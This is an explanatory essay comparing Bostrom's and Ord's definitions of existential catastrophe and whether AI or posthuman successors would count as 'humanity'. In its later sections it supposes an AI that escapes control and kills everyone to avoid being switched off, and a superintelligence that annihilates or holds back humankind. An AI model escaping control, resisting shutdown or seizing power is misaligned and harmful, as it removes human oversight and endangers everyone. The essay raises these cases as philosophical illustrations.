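# Does existential catastrophe mean the end of humans or the end of intelligent life from Earth?

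## What is an existential catastrophe, and whose loss does it describe?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends, or drastically and permanently reduces, the future prospects of humanity or of some wider group that includes humanity. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Researchers use both terms when they study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known definitions come from two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and for most disasters the choice between them hardly matters. An asteroid that sterilised the planet would qualify under both. But Bostrom writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and Ord of "humanity", while other people mean only the human species. The difference matters when something might take humanity's place, because intelligent life from Earth could then outlast the human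 species.

Writers often confuse existential risk with existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the vocabulary from Convergence Analysis, cites a sentence by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who gave certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, that is the chance of creating a risk, but they presumably meant the chance of causing a catastrophe. Existential risks already exist, whereas Bostrom (2013) could still write in *Existential Risks FAQ* that "no existential catastrophe has ever occurred".

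### Extinction and lost potential

The term goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how severely. An existential risk is global in scope and "terminal" in severity. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The prisoner survives but loses the life he hoped to lead. For a whole civilisation, the definition therefore needs two clauses, one on premature extinction and one on lost potential.

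The second clause covers cases such as a nuclear war that kills most people and leaves the rest farming by hand. Earlier generations have already burned the easily reached coal and oil and mined the richest ores, so no later society manages to rebuild industry. People live this way for a few hundred thousand years and then die out. The human species survives the war, but it permanently loses whatever a technological civilisation might have done in that time.

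Bostrom called this class of outcome a "crunch". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives a very similar case that a definition based on extinction alone would miss. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes unrecoverable collapse from extinction and from a third possibility, dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

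The definition counts extinction only if it comes early, because extinction at some point is certain. Even a species that lasted as long as physics allows would die out at the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, and Greaves points out that calling this a catastrophe would not help anyone make decisions. Lost potential counts only if the loss is permanent and very large. Long-term potential means the range of good futures still open, and a dark age that ends closes off few of them for ever, however horrible it is to live through. Bostrom counts even a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as recoverable.

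Ord deliberately leaves vague how much potential must be lost. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The catastrophe need not be violent. Ord would count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the damage may be impossible to undo.

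### Why the death toll is the wrong measure

It may still seem odd to class the farmers with the dead. The reasoning for doing so owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

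Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. Measured by deaths, they would be right. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion, and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit still thought the second difference "very much greater". Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so almost all of human history may lie ahead, and only the war that kills everyone is certain to prevent it.

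Bostrom's FAQ calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, there could be 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life. At roughly a century each, that is 10<sup>16</sup> lives, over a million times the number of people alive today. Eighty million extra deaths, though terrible, are few by comparison. The calculation also shows why the farmers belong in the definition. Parfit's 99% war is the lesser disaster only if the survivors can recover. If they never do, most of what extinction would have destroyed is lost anyway.

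People with different theories of value can accept the argument, and Parfit named two such groups. Classical utilitarians care about total happiness, which extinction would vastly reduce. Others think the mere sum of happiness matters little and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Extinction would prevent the highest achievements in these areas, which are probably still centuries away.

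Thirty-five years later, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put the puzzle to British participants in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, replacing 99% with 80%. Among the 213 people in the control group who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% thought the gap between near-extinction and extinction was greater, so most answered as Parfit had guessed. The share choosing that gap was 50% in a group that first read a short text about the long-term consequences, and 77% in a group told that survival would lead to a very long future, better than the present in every conceivable way. Inattention to the future seems to explain part of the disagreement, though half of those who read the text about long-term consequences still chose the other gap.

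People also care about the deaths themselves. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the reasons their participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Bostrom and Ord can accept all three. They define existential catastrophe by its effect on the future, which leaves room to count the suffering it causes as a further evil.

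### Four wordings

The definitions of existential catastrophe differ on whose future is lost. Below, "bearer" means the being or group whose extinction or lost potential a definition counts.

| Definition | On extinction | On lost potential | Bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | An outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" | An outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" | Intelligent life that began on Earth |
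| Bostrom, 2013 | The "extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", if it comes before that life has fulfilled its potential | The "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" | The same |
| Ord, 2020 | No separate clause; extinction is the most obvious way to lose all potential | The "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" | Humanity, including any new moral agents it gives rise to |
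| The plain sense, as Greaves states it | The "extinction of the human species" | None | *Homo sapiens* |

Between 2002 and 2013 Bostrom added the word "desirable" to his definition, because "potential" alone could include potential for a very advanced civilisation that nobody would want. Ord counts extinction as a form of lost potential, so his definition needs only one clause, but it covers the same two kinds of case. Ord extends the term to new moral agents in his own explanation of it, which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reprints.

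The plain sense has few defenders as a full definition. Greaves offers it as a first attempt but soon drops it, partly because it lacks the word "premature" and partly because it focuses on the species. It is still useful for some purposes. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that Bostrom's definition also includes irrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but sets these aside to ask "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" Someone estimating the danger from asteroids or engineered viruses can make a lot of progress without deciding what a good future looks like.

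Under the plain, species-specific definition, the end of *Homo sapiens* is itself an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definitions are bearer-neutral, meaning the survivors need not be biologically human. Ord's definition is also bearer-neutral once it includes new moral agents.

### Who counts, and what counts as a good future

A definition of existential catastrophe that mentions lost potential must specify both the bearer of the loss and a standard for judging the bearer's future. The two are easy to confuse. In a case from Bostrom's 2002 paper, changing the standard changes the verdict even though the bearer stays the same. Suppose humanity makes a smooth transition to a flourishing, technologically advanced world, but the transition takes eighty years and almost everyone alive at the start has died by then. Most people would call this a success. But if "desirable" means desirable with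 special reference to the people alive at the start, many of whom badly wanted to see that world, the same outcome is an existential disaster. Bostrom raises this problem but chooses not to settle it.

The standard also affects the extinction clause. Bostrom concedes that if it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, then humanity's voluntary disappearance should not count as a disaster. Less extreme views also raise doubts about how bad extinction would be. Greaves observes that premature extinction is enormously bad if the value of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. This is much less clear on theories that ask whether an outcome is worse for particular people, or that give relieving suffering strong priority over adding happiness. Ord chose not to specify exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

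The word "humanity" does not always make clear who or what suffers the loss. It can refer to a biological species, to the people alive at some moment, or to something those people carry on together. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, discusses a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick in which the species survives, "but a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost". A reader who takes the word in that richer sense could think humanity had ended while billions of human beings were still alive.

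### Who might come after

The bearer question matters because humans might have successors. A successor is any being that takes humanity's place, whether it evolved, was genetically engineered, or began as a human mind on a computer or as an AI system. A posthuman is a descendant of humans that has changed so much that it is no longer biologically human. An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's computations. Bostrom supposes that a successful transfer would preserve the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness, so an upload might regard itself as the same person with a new body.

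AI succession means that AI systems replace humans as the beings that shape the future. It can happen with or without human extinction. People might live on in comfort for thousands of years with almost no influence over events.

When philosophers ask whether a successor would be adequate, they often discuss two properties, sentience and moral agency. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Greaves treats a high degree of it, together with intelligence, as what makes humans special among the species on Earth. Ord emphasises moral agency, the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A being could have one property without the other. A newborn baby is sentient but not yet a moral agent, and an AI system might conceivably follow moral arguments and act on them without feeling anything.

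Suppose that over several centuries people have fewer and fewer children, without any war or plague, until the last human dies of old age. By then, conscious machines that people built live on Earth and several other planets. They enjoy their lives, argue about right and wrong, write music, and continue the scientific research that humans began. On the species-specific definition, this is an existential catastrophe whatever the machines are like. Parfit's comparison doesn't directly apply, because his war leaves no successors. Bostrom and Ord both allow for successors, so for them the answer depends on how good the machines' future is and how it compares with the futures that humans could have had.

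## Why did Bostrom write "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not "the human species"?

Bostrom gave no reason for the phrase when he first published it in 2002, and the same paper often uses "humankind" or "our species" instead. He explained the choice in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), where he saw no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species marks the limit of what is worth preserving. Readers have to infer his reasons for the 2002 wording from the rest of that paper and from his other writing of the time, most of which is about using technology to change human beings.

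### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. One class, "bangs", covers the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a fairly sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. His definitions of the other three all refer to "posthumanity". In a footnote, he describes this as a society of technologically enhanced beings, far cleverer and longer-lived than people today, that "we might one day be able to become".

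In a crunch, human life continues but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. This could happen if farmers survived a nuclear war but never rebuilt industry, or if a world government used surveillance or mind control to stop progress for good. Bostrom's model for the second case is *Brave New World*.

In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". For example, the whole future might reflect the tastes of a single egoist who uploaded, improved their own mind so quickly that nobody could compete, and then prevented everyone else from uploading.

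In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but then changes, slowly and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or survive only as traces. Bostrom's main example is evolution among uploads and machine minds, where competition would work much faster than it does among animals because these minds can copy themselves almost instantly. Those who spent some of their resources on play or other "hobbies" would lose ground to those who spent everything on growth, and the activities that won might not involve any consciousness. He thought the only remedy might be an authority strong enough to favour the hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else.

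In three of the four classes, then, becoming posthuman is a condition of success. This is clearest in a kind of crunch that Bostrom calls "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult to achieve. Nobody need die early, and life might be as good as it is now or somewhat better, yet he lists this as an existential disaster. He also accepts that a humanity that never developed technology would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster, because the lack of technology would itself be one.

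A definition that named the human species would fit badly with these four classes. If everybody became posthuman, *Homo sapiens* might no longer exist, and Bostrom hoped for something of that kind. He needed to define the catastrophe in terms of something that could survive that change. He does not give this reason in 2002, but it is hard to see how the four classes could otherwise fit under one definition.

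### Humankind, our species and intelligent life

Bostrom does not use the phrase consistently. Just after the definition, he adds that in an existential risk "humankind as a whole is imperiled". He writes that past disasters have not determined "the long-term fate of our species", and that people during the Cold War feared a nuclear war might "annihilate our species". Elsewhere he describes a global risk as one that affects all of humankind "(and our successors)".

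The choice of term makes no difference for a nuclear war or an asteroid, because humans were the only intelligent life from Earth when Bostrom wrote. It matters for machines, because one of the "bangs" (sudden disasters) on his list is a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind, and such a machine would itself seem to be intelligent and from Earth.

In another footnote, Bostrom considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He says this would be a shriek unless the machine were too limited to "count as some form of posthumanity". A sufficiently capable machine could apparently count as posthumanity even if no human being had turned into it. That use of the word is broader than his own explanation of it, which mentions only what we might become.

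The paper's abstract changed too. In a draft abstract that Bostrom posted to a mailing list in May 2001, existential risks threaten "the survival of intelligent life" or "the potential of human civilization". In the published abstract, the first danger is "our extinction", and the second is the loss of what "Earth-originating intelligent life" could become. The broad term and the human term swapped places, which suggests that Bostrom wasn't drawing a careful line between them. He probably assumed that the future of intelligent life from Earth was *our* future, whatever bodies it had.

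### The transhumanist background

Bostrom was then one of the best-known transhumanists and had helped to found the World Transhumanist Association. In an April 1998 email announcing the movement's joint statement, he recalled that he usually summed up transhumanism in one sentence: "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations" (Bostrom, 1998, *Transhumanist Declaration*).

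In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) rejects an assumption he attributes to most forecasters and nearly all politicians, that wealth and tools can change but human nature is fixed. He then lists developments that might follow once we drop this idea, several of them perhaps within seventy years, including superintelligent machines, greatly extended lives and the uploading of minds into computers. The same list has an entry headed "Extinction of intelligent life", which covers terrorism, nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. People who uploaded themselves would have left human biology behind, but Bostrom counts uploading as an opportunity, so the extinction he feared was the end of minds rather than the end of human biology.

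Bostrom is more explicit in an earlier essay, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), which discusses the Doomsday argument. This argument tries to estimate how long humanity will last from the number of people born so far. It starts with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You draw number 7 from one of them without knowing which urn it is. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so if both urns were equally likely beforehand, you should now be 99.999% confident that you have the small one. The argument treats your place in the order of human births, roughly the sixty billionth, like the number on the ball. It concludes that the total number of humans who will ever live is more likely to be low than you had thought.

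The answer depends on who counts towards the total. In a footnote to the word "humankind", Bostrom adds, "Or its biological or electronical successors." He says we might include some future computers of superhuman intelligence if we think it would be no real doomsday for "something arguably superior" to replace human beings. He leaves that judgment to the reader and does not yet claim that replacement would be harmless, but his remark contains the main idea of the definition that appeared five years later.

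In the 1997 essay, Bostrom also expected people to be less willing to accept a gradual replacement of humans by superintelligent computers if they generally believed that computers could never be conscious.

Other people in the same circles thought about extinction in similar terms. Yudkowsky (2000), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, defined failure in *The Plan to Singularity* as an event that "destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System". In *The Major League Extinction Challenge*, Brown asked members of a mailing list for plausible ways that a civilisation could die out, and ruled that a genuine extinction must eradicate "all sentient life". Brown was this strict because the list was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. If machines had merely replaced their makers, the machines could have spread through space, and the lack of signs would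 be just as puzzling.

Neither of these writers uses "Earth-originating", and Bostrom's 1998 essay and 2001 abstract have only "intelligent life". The qualifier may come from the same debate about aliens. In *Fermi Paradox in the news*, Bostrom (2000) discussed what we could infer from a second source of intelligent life nearby. Another member of the mailing list told him that he might need to refine the term. He replied "Yes and no", because the exact definition made little difference for that purpose. Anyone who writes about several possible sources of intelligence needs to say which one they mean, and "Earth-originating" does that. This explanation of the phrase's origin is a guess, which Bostrom does not confirm.

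The transhumanist movement's joint statement takes a similar view of who matters morally. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration*, a group that included Bostrom and David Pearce drafted it in 1998, and it reached its present eight points in 2009. The *Déclaration transhumaniste*, a French translation of the 2002 text, calls for the well-being of everything that has feelings, whether human, artificial, posthuman or animal. The current version, Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Declaration*, also calls reducing existential risks an urgent priority.

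The Declaration extends concern to anything that can feel, while Bostrom's definition of existential risk is about anything intelligent. The first group includes cows, which will not found a civilisation, and excludes any machine that might found one but has no feelings. Transhumanism explains why he looked beyond the human species, but not by itself why he chose intelligence.

It also did not commit him to welcoming every successor. In a postscript of September 2001 to his introduction, Bostrom admitted that the pursuit of better technology might make us lose "some of the things that we regard as most valuable". He warned of a utopia whose builders had forgotten to include what people care about most. This is close to what he would call a shriek or a whimper a few months later. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues for a concept of dignity that posthumans could share,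 but claims it only for "many possible posthuman beings", not for all. One contributor to the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies found his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" and complained that he treated risk as a threat.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

The wording changed little over the next few years. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replaced "annihilate" with "cause the extinction of" and kept the rest. Bostrom also listed whether Earth-originating life will go extinct and whether human biology will be transformed as separate basic questions about the future.

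Bostrom made larger changes in the 2013 paper. He now said outright that by "humanity" he meant Earth-originating intelligent life, and he rewrote the four classes, replacing posthumanity with technological maturity as the standard. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. The old and new classes match roughly as follows.

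| 2002 | 2013 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bang: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster | Human extinction: humanity dies out before technological maturity | The end need not be sudden |
| Crunch: human life continues but can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | The test is capability, not the kind of being |
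| Shriek: posthumanity arrives but realises very little of what is desirable | Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | The same change of test |
| Whimper: a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Flawed realization if the decline was built in from the start; otherwise subsequent ruination | One class becomes two |

The new standard does not require people to become posthuman. A footnote in the 2013 paper says that a mature civilisation need not use every technology within its reach, as long as it could develop and deploy them quickly if it chose. A society of ordinary humans who could redesign their bodies but chose not to would therefore count as mature. A world that had permanently closed off the posthuman option was a crunch by definition in 2002, but under the 2013 definition, if it has all the relevant capabilities,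 whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether it has given up most of the value it could have had.

The paper's wording is still loose in places. Its first class of existential risk is still called "human extinction", and a note on typical estimates of existential risk cites an informal poll of experts, whose median answer was a 19% chance that "the human species" would die out by 2100. Under the paper's own definition, the human species dying out is a different event from an existential catastrophe.

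### The argument of 2013

Bostrom argues for the broader phrase in a single paragraph of his 2013 paper. He says we have no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". Biologists often use interbreeding to test whether two populations belong to one species. If a rearrangement of chromosomes spread through the population until our descendants could no longer have had children with anyone alive today, they would be a new species by that test. But if they still thought, quarrelled and raised families much as we do, it is difficult to name anything of value that the world would have lost.

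Bostrom concludes that if our species evolved or modified itself until it could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might be very desirable, depending on what we became. He adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

The premise supports the first conclusion well, but the second needs more support. Even if crossing the species boundary does no harm, staying on this side of it would be a great loss only if some transformed futures were far better than anything open to unmodified humans. Bostrom believes some would be. He thinks biological limits, as well as disease and poverty, often mar present lives, and that mature technology could produce "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". A reader who thinks unmodified people could have nearly all of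 that value would accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

Bostrom also gives a reason for caution about transformation. He thinks we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve our ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. He imagines a completely reliable genie that grants humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a dismal future that merely looked best at the time. A permanent ban on changing human nature would close off options, but so would an irreversible change that people made before they understood what they were giving up. Bostrom therefore wants our values to remain uncorrupted as we gain knowledge and power.

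A footnote defines "intelligent" as "capable of developing language, science, technology, and cumulative culture". Culture is cumulative when each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. Because the definition requires only the capacity, people who lived long before writing or science count as intelligent life. Dogs and cows can suffer, but they lack this capacity and so don't count.

The definition of intelligence doesn't mention feelings or morality, so an unconscious machine could meet it by doing science and building on its results. Bostrom recognized this gap. When he considers another species evolving after our extinction, he remarks that intelligence may be necessary for a desirable future "but it is not sufficient". His definition of existential catastrophe uses intelligence to specify who has to survive, and addresses the value of their survival separately by requiring *desirable*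 development.

### From gradual change to replacement by machines

That paragraph in the 2013 paper is about us becoming something else. In his FAQ from the same year, Bostrom goes further and writes that if we were to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines", this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if our successors' quality of life were far inferior to ours. Being replaced is different from changing, so the argument about species needs further support to cover it.

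The argument depends on the claim that whatever we have reason to value can exist in a machine. The point about interbreeding doesn't establish this, because someone could agree that chromosomes are morally irrelevant and still think that only a living brain can be conscious. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes that a technologically mature civilisation could build "entirely artificial types of sentient, superintelligent minds". He also describes a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, and calls it rich and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". So the argument requires both that machines can be conscious and that the ones that take over actually are.

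The argument must also show that continuity doesn't matter, or that the machines would have enough continuity with humans. When a species changes gradually, each generation raises the next and passes on its language, memories and unfinished work. A machine civilisation might inherit all of this or none of it.

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks of humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects", which includes the search for knowledge, particular cultural traditions and our hopes for our grandchildren. Adams says that continuity matters as much to this project as to a person's plans for their own life, and that the shape of human history is of interest beyond the quality of life at any one time. Bostrom uses the passage to show that people who are not utilitarians also have reason to prevent existential catastrophes. But the passage fits awkwardly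 with his choice of "Earth-originating intelligent life". On Adams's view, machines that took up human projects might be acceptable successors. If equally happy machines discarded those projects, something important would have ended, although intelligent life from Earth would have survived in both cases.

The definition itself covers both kinds of machine. Readers noticed this before the paper was published. In a forum thread about the December 2011 draft, titled *Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity"*, one reader objected that unfriendly AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with ours, are also "Earth-originating intelligent life". Another reader agreed that they would be intelligent and would originate on Earth, "but perhaps not 'life'".

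Bostrom evidently meant "Earth-originating intelligent life" to include machines, even though his argument for the phrase is mostly about descendants. In the FAQ, he refers to our possible successors, including intelligent machines, as "new life forms". A footnote in the 2013 paper says that a sufficiently powerful "superintelligent-machine civilization" would already count as technologically mature.

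### Whose lives the estimates count

Bostrom includes non-biological minds when he estimates how many future lives would be lost in an existential catastrophe. His smallest figure, 10<sup>16</sup> lives, is for biological humans who never leave Earth. But he says that the relevant number is "how many descendants we could have in total". He thinks the part of the universe that we could reach has room for at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, he puts the figure at 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience or more, which is at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives of a century each.

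The difference comes from the assumptions in his notes. For biological humans, he assumes that one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, with room for a billion people for a billion years. That averages 10<sup>15</sup> years of human life per star. For emulated minds, he assumes that the computers around a star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and that a human brain performs 10<sup>17</sup>, so the computers could run 10<sup>25</sup> minds at once. Over five billion years, which he takes as the average life of a star, those minds would have 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> years of experience.

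Per star, then, emulated minds get about 10<sup>20</sup> times as much life as biological humans. The two totals differ by the same factor, so all the biological humans who could ever live on habitable planets within reach would amount to about one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the larger total.

The case for reducing existential risk depends heavily on which figure is used. If there are 10<sup>16</sup> potential lives, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10<sup>8</sup> expected lives. (The FAQ gives a number a hundred times larger, apparently because Bostrom forgot to convert the percentage.) If there are 10<sup>52</sup>, the same reduction is worth 10<sup>44</sup>, or 10<sup>42</sup> if the estimate has only a 1% chance of being right.

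Someone who thinks only biological humans count cannot use these last numbers, though 10<sup>16</sup> lives is large enough for most purposes. These numbers also depend on Bostrom's stated moral assumption that lives usually have positive value, and that this value adds up the same way regardless of when the lives take place or whether they already exist.

However, the estimates don't settle what to think of AI systems in general. The 10<sup>54</sup> years are those of emulated *human* brains, whose thoughts and feelings would presumably resemble ours. Someone who counts those years has to give up the requirement of a biological body, but doesn't have to accept that every intelligent machine would do as well.

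### Must a catastrophe be bad?

Between the two papers, Bostrom also changed his mind about whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad. In 2002 he made his exception for voluntary extinction because he defined a bang on the unstated assumption that being alive is no worse than not existing. On that view, humanity's collective suicide would be an existential disaster only if it were a mistake.

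By 2013 Bostrom counted every premature extinction of humanity, in his broad sense of "humanity", as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value imply that it would be "relatively benign". He says that being bad all things considered "is not part of the definition", though he expects most existential catastrophes to be bad. One might even be beneficial, for instance if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

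This change allows people who disagree about ethics to agree on whether humanity has gone extinct. A pessimist in the tradition of Schopenhauer and a utilitarian who hopes for 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives can both call a lifeless planet an existential catastrophe and disagree only about whether to regret it. Bostrom's categories of extinction and permanent stagnation now have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination still require a value judgement. He compares the concept of existential catastrophe to that of democracy. A black hole is clearly not a democracy, but classifying some governments requires taking a position on what democracy ought to be.

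The 2013 definition uses the word "catastrophe" oddly and connects the concept more loosely to what people should do. Both papers recommend a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under the 2013 definition, following maxipok could mean preventing an extinction that was better than survival, which was impossible under the 2002 definition because such an extinction did not count as a disaster. Bostrom says the rule has exceptions, and in a footnote he says that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia" in case it decides, after long and careful thought, that a quick end would be preferable, though he considers such a decision fairly unlikely.

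If intelligent machines from Earth outlive the last human, "humanity" in Bostrom's sense has not gone extinct, so the descriptive rule for extinction does not apply. Provided the machines are technologically mature, the outcome is a catastrophe only if it is a flawed realization or later comes to ruin, and deciding that requires judging how good the machines' future is.

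## Whom does Ord mean by "humanity"?

Ord means human beings and any new moral agents they give rise to. Bostrom uses "humanity" as a technical term for Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord uses the word in its everyday sense when he writes of risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and he widens it only in a short passage explaining the definition. In the wider sense, an AI system could belong to humanity only if it came from us and could recognise moral reasons and act on them.

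### Why the definition names humans

Ord's definition refers to humanity, but he does not deny the value of animals, the natural world, aliens or whatever might succeed *Homo sapiens*. "It is not that I think only humans count," he writes. He singles humans out because, as far as we know, no other beings are "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument". Humans can look at the world and decide to do what is best, and if humanity fails, this "upwards force" will vanish. He adds that if we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" in his definition should include them.

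So Ord values humanity largely for what it can do. Suppose a virus killed every human and left all other animals unharmed. The world would still contain much that Ord cares about, such as forests, whales and chimpanzees. But nobody would be left to deflect an asteroid, or to notice that a parasite was causing terrible suffering and look for a cure. Ord counts such actions as part of our potential, because the value of what we do depends partly on its effects on non-humans.

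Parfit had a similar thought in a later book, *On What Matters*. *Ethics of existential risk* quotes him calling us "the animals that can both understand and respond to reasons", and perhaps the only rational beings in the universe. Ord concludes that if we are the only ones, responsibility for the history of the universe is entirely ours. The argument is weaker if aliens, or a species that evolved after us, could take on that responsibility.

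If humanity matters as an agent, a future full of contented people might still be an existential catastrophe. Ord's examples of dystopia, which Convergence Analysis reprints, include worlds that "forever fail to recognise some key form of harm or injustice". In one such world, ten billion people could be rich and happy but keep far more animals than that in misery, having permanently lost the ability to question it. Someone who looked only at the human lives would think this future had gone well. On Ord's view, humanity would have failed at something only it could do, but whether the failure is large enough to be an existential catastrophe depends on how much the animals' suffering matters.

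Ord also thinks of humanity as more than a collection of individuals. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns quotes his remark that "it is not the human that is remarkable, but humanity". Ord's reason is that cooperation allowed people to form something greater than themselves. Finneron-Burns infers that humanity in this sense would remain the same even if different people replaced everyone now alive, as happens every century or so. This may explain why a baby belongs to humanity although it cannot follow a moral argument. The capacity Ord cares about belongs to the group, which new kinds of members could join without ending it.

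Ord does not always keep to the wider sense of "humanity". When he sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in, he describes extinction as "a world without humans". This is probably shorthand, since humans are the only members of humanity so far, but by his own explanation of "humanity", a world without humans that was full of moral machines would not count as extinction.

### Moral agency compared with intelligence

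Bostrom asks whether the survivors could develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Greaves explains that such abilities matter so much because humans' greater intelligence has made them the only species to develop technologies that allow huge rises in population and living standards, and the only one with a realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe. These abilities would be just as useful to a civilisation that shaped the future badly. Bostrom deals with that separately, by requiring the development to be desirable. Ord's test is already partly about values, because a moral agent can at least notice that things are going wrong and try to change them.

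The two tests can give different answers even when no machines are involved. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes people's ability to reason, so that *Homo sapiens* survives without complex language, art or science. Both tests give the same answer in that case, since people could no longer do research or discuss right and wrong. Suppose instead that the virus left people as clever as before but unable to respond to moral reasons. They would still build power stations and write textbooks, but they would keep a promise only when it benefited them.

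On Bostrom's definition, intelligent life would have survived, and whether the virus had caused an existential catastrophe would depend on how the infected people's future turned out. On Ord's view, the virus would have destroyed the capacity that led him to name humanity. The infected people would still be human, but they would have lost much of their potential to make the world better.

Bostrom also wants humanity to keep its ability to find out what is valuable and to act on it. But he gives this as a reason for caution about irreversible changes, not as a condition for counting as "humanity".

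The definitions also differ on where successors must come from. Bostrom requires only that they originate on Earth, while Ord requires that we gave rise to them. Any machine that people build on Earth meets both conditions, so this difference matters mainly for a new species that evolves here after our extinction.

### A brilliant AI that cannot respond to moral reasons

Suppose a company builds an AI system to make scientific discoveries. It becomes better at this than any human scientist, escapes control, and kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. For the next thousand years its copies prove theorems, map distant galaxies and build on one another's results, but no moral argument can affect what they do.

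In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, Ord considers the creation of agents more intelligent than us the most plausible source of existential risk from AI. The scientific machines easily pass Bostrom's test of intelligence, so by Bostrom's definition humanity has not gone extinct, and whether the outcome is a catastrophe depends on what their civilisation achieves. By Ord's definition, the outcome is a catastrophe whatever they achieve. The machines are not moral agents, so they do not belong to humanity, and humanity's potential ended with the last human being.

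It may be hard to tell whether a machine lacks moral agency. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled that the leading systems of 2019 learned by playing games. If such a system shot at figures on a screen, it was unclear whether it was doing anything like killing as we understand it or just making a move in a game. Language models have since learned from vast amounts of human writing and can often answer even advanced questions in moral philosophy well. But Ord thought a big question remained: "Does that knowledge of morality actually guide it?"

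Moral agency requires both knowing the moral arguments and being able to act on them. An AI that could recite every argument against murder, but could never be moved by one, would fail Ord's test. A human murderer may not care about the arguments either, but we usually blame him because we think he could have acted on them. If the scientific machines also had that ability, they would count as moral agents, and humanity in Ord's sense would have survived the killing of every human being.

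The future of wicked moral agents could still be an existential catastrophe, because Ord's definition covers unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. In practice, these agents differ from machines that cannot respond to moral reasons, because someone might eventually persuade the agents to behave better.

Moral agency does not guarantee a good future either. In another of Ord's dystopias, we deliberately replace ourselves with something, such as "machines incapable of feeling", without realising that it is much less valuable. If these machines could respond to moral reasons, they would belong to humanity under Ord's explanation, but replacing everyone with them would still be on his list of catastrophes. The two positions are compatible because a catastrophe in his sense requires a loss of potential, not the disappearance of every moral agent.

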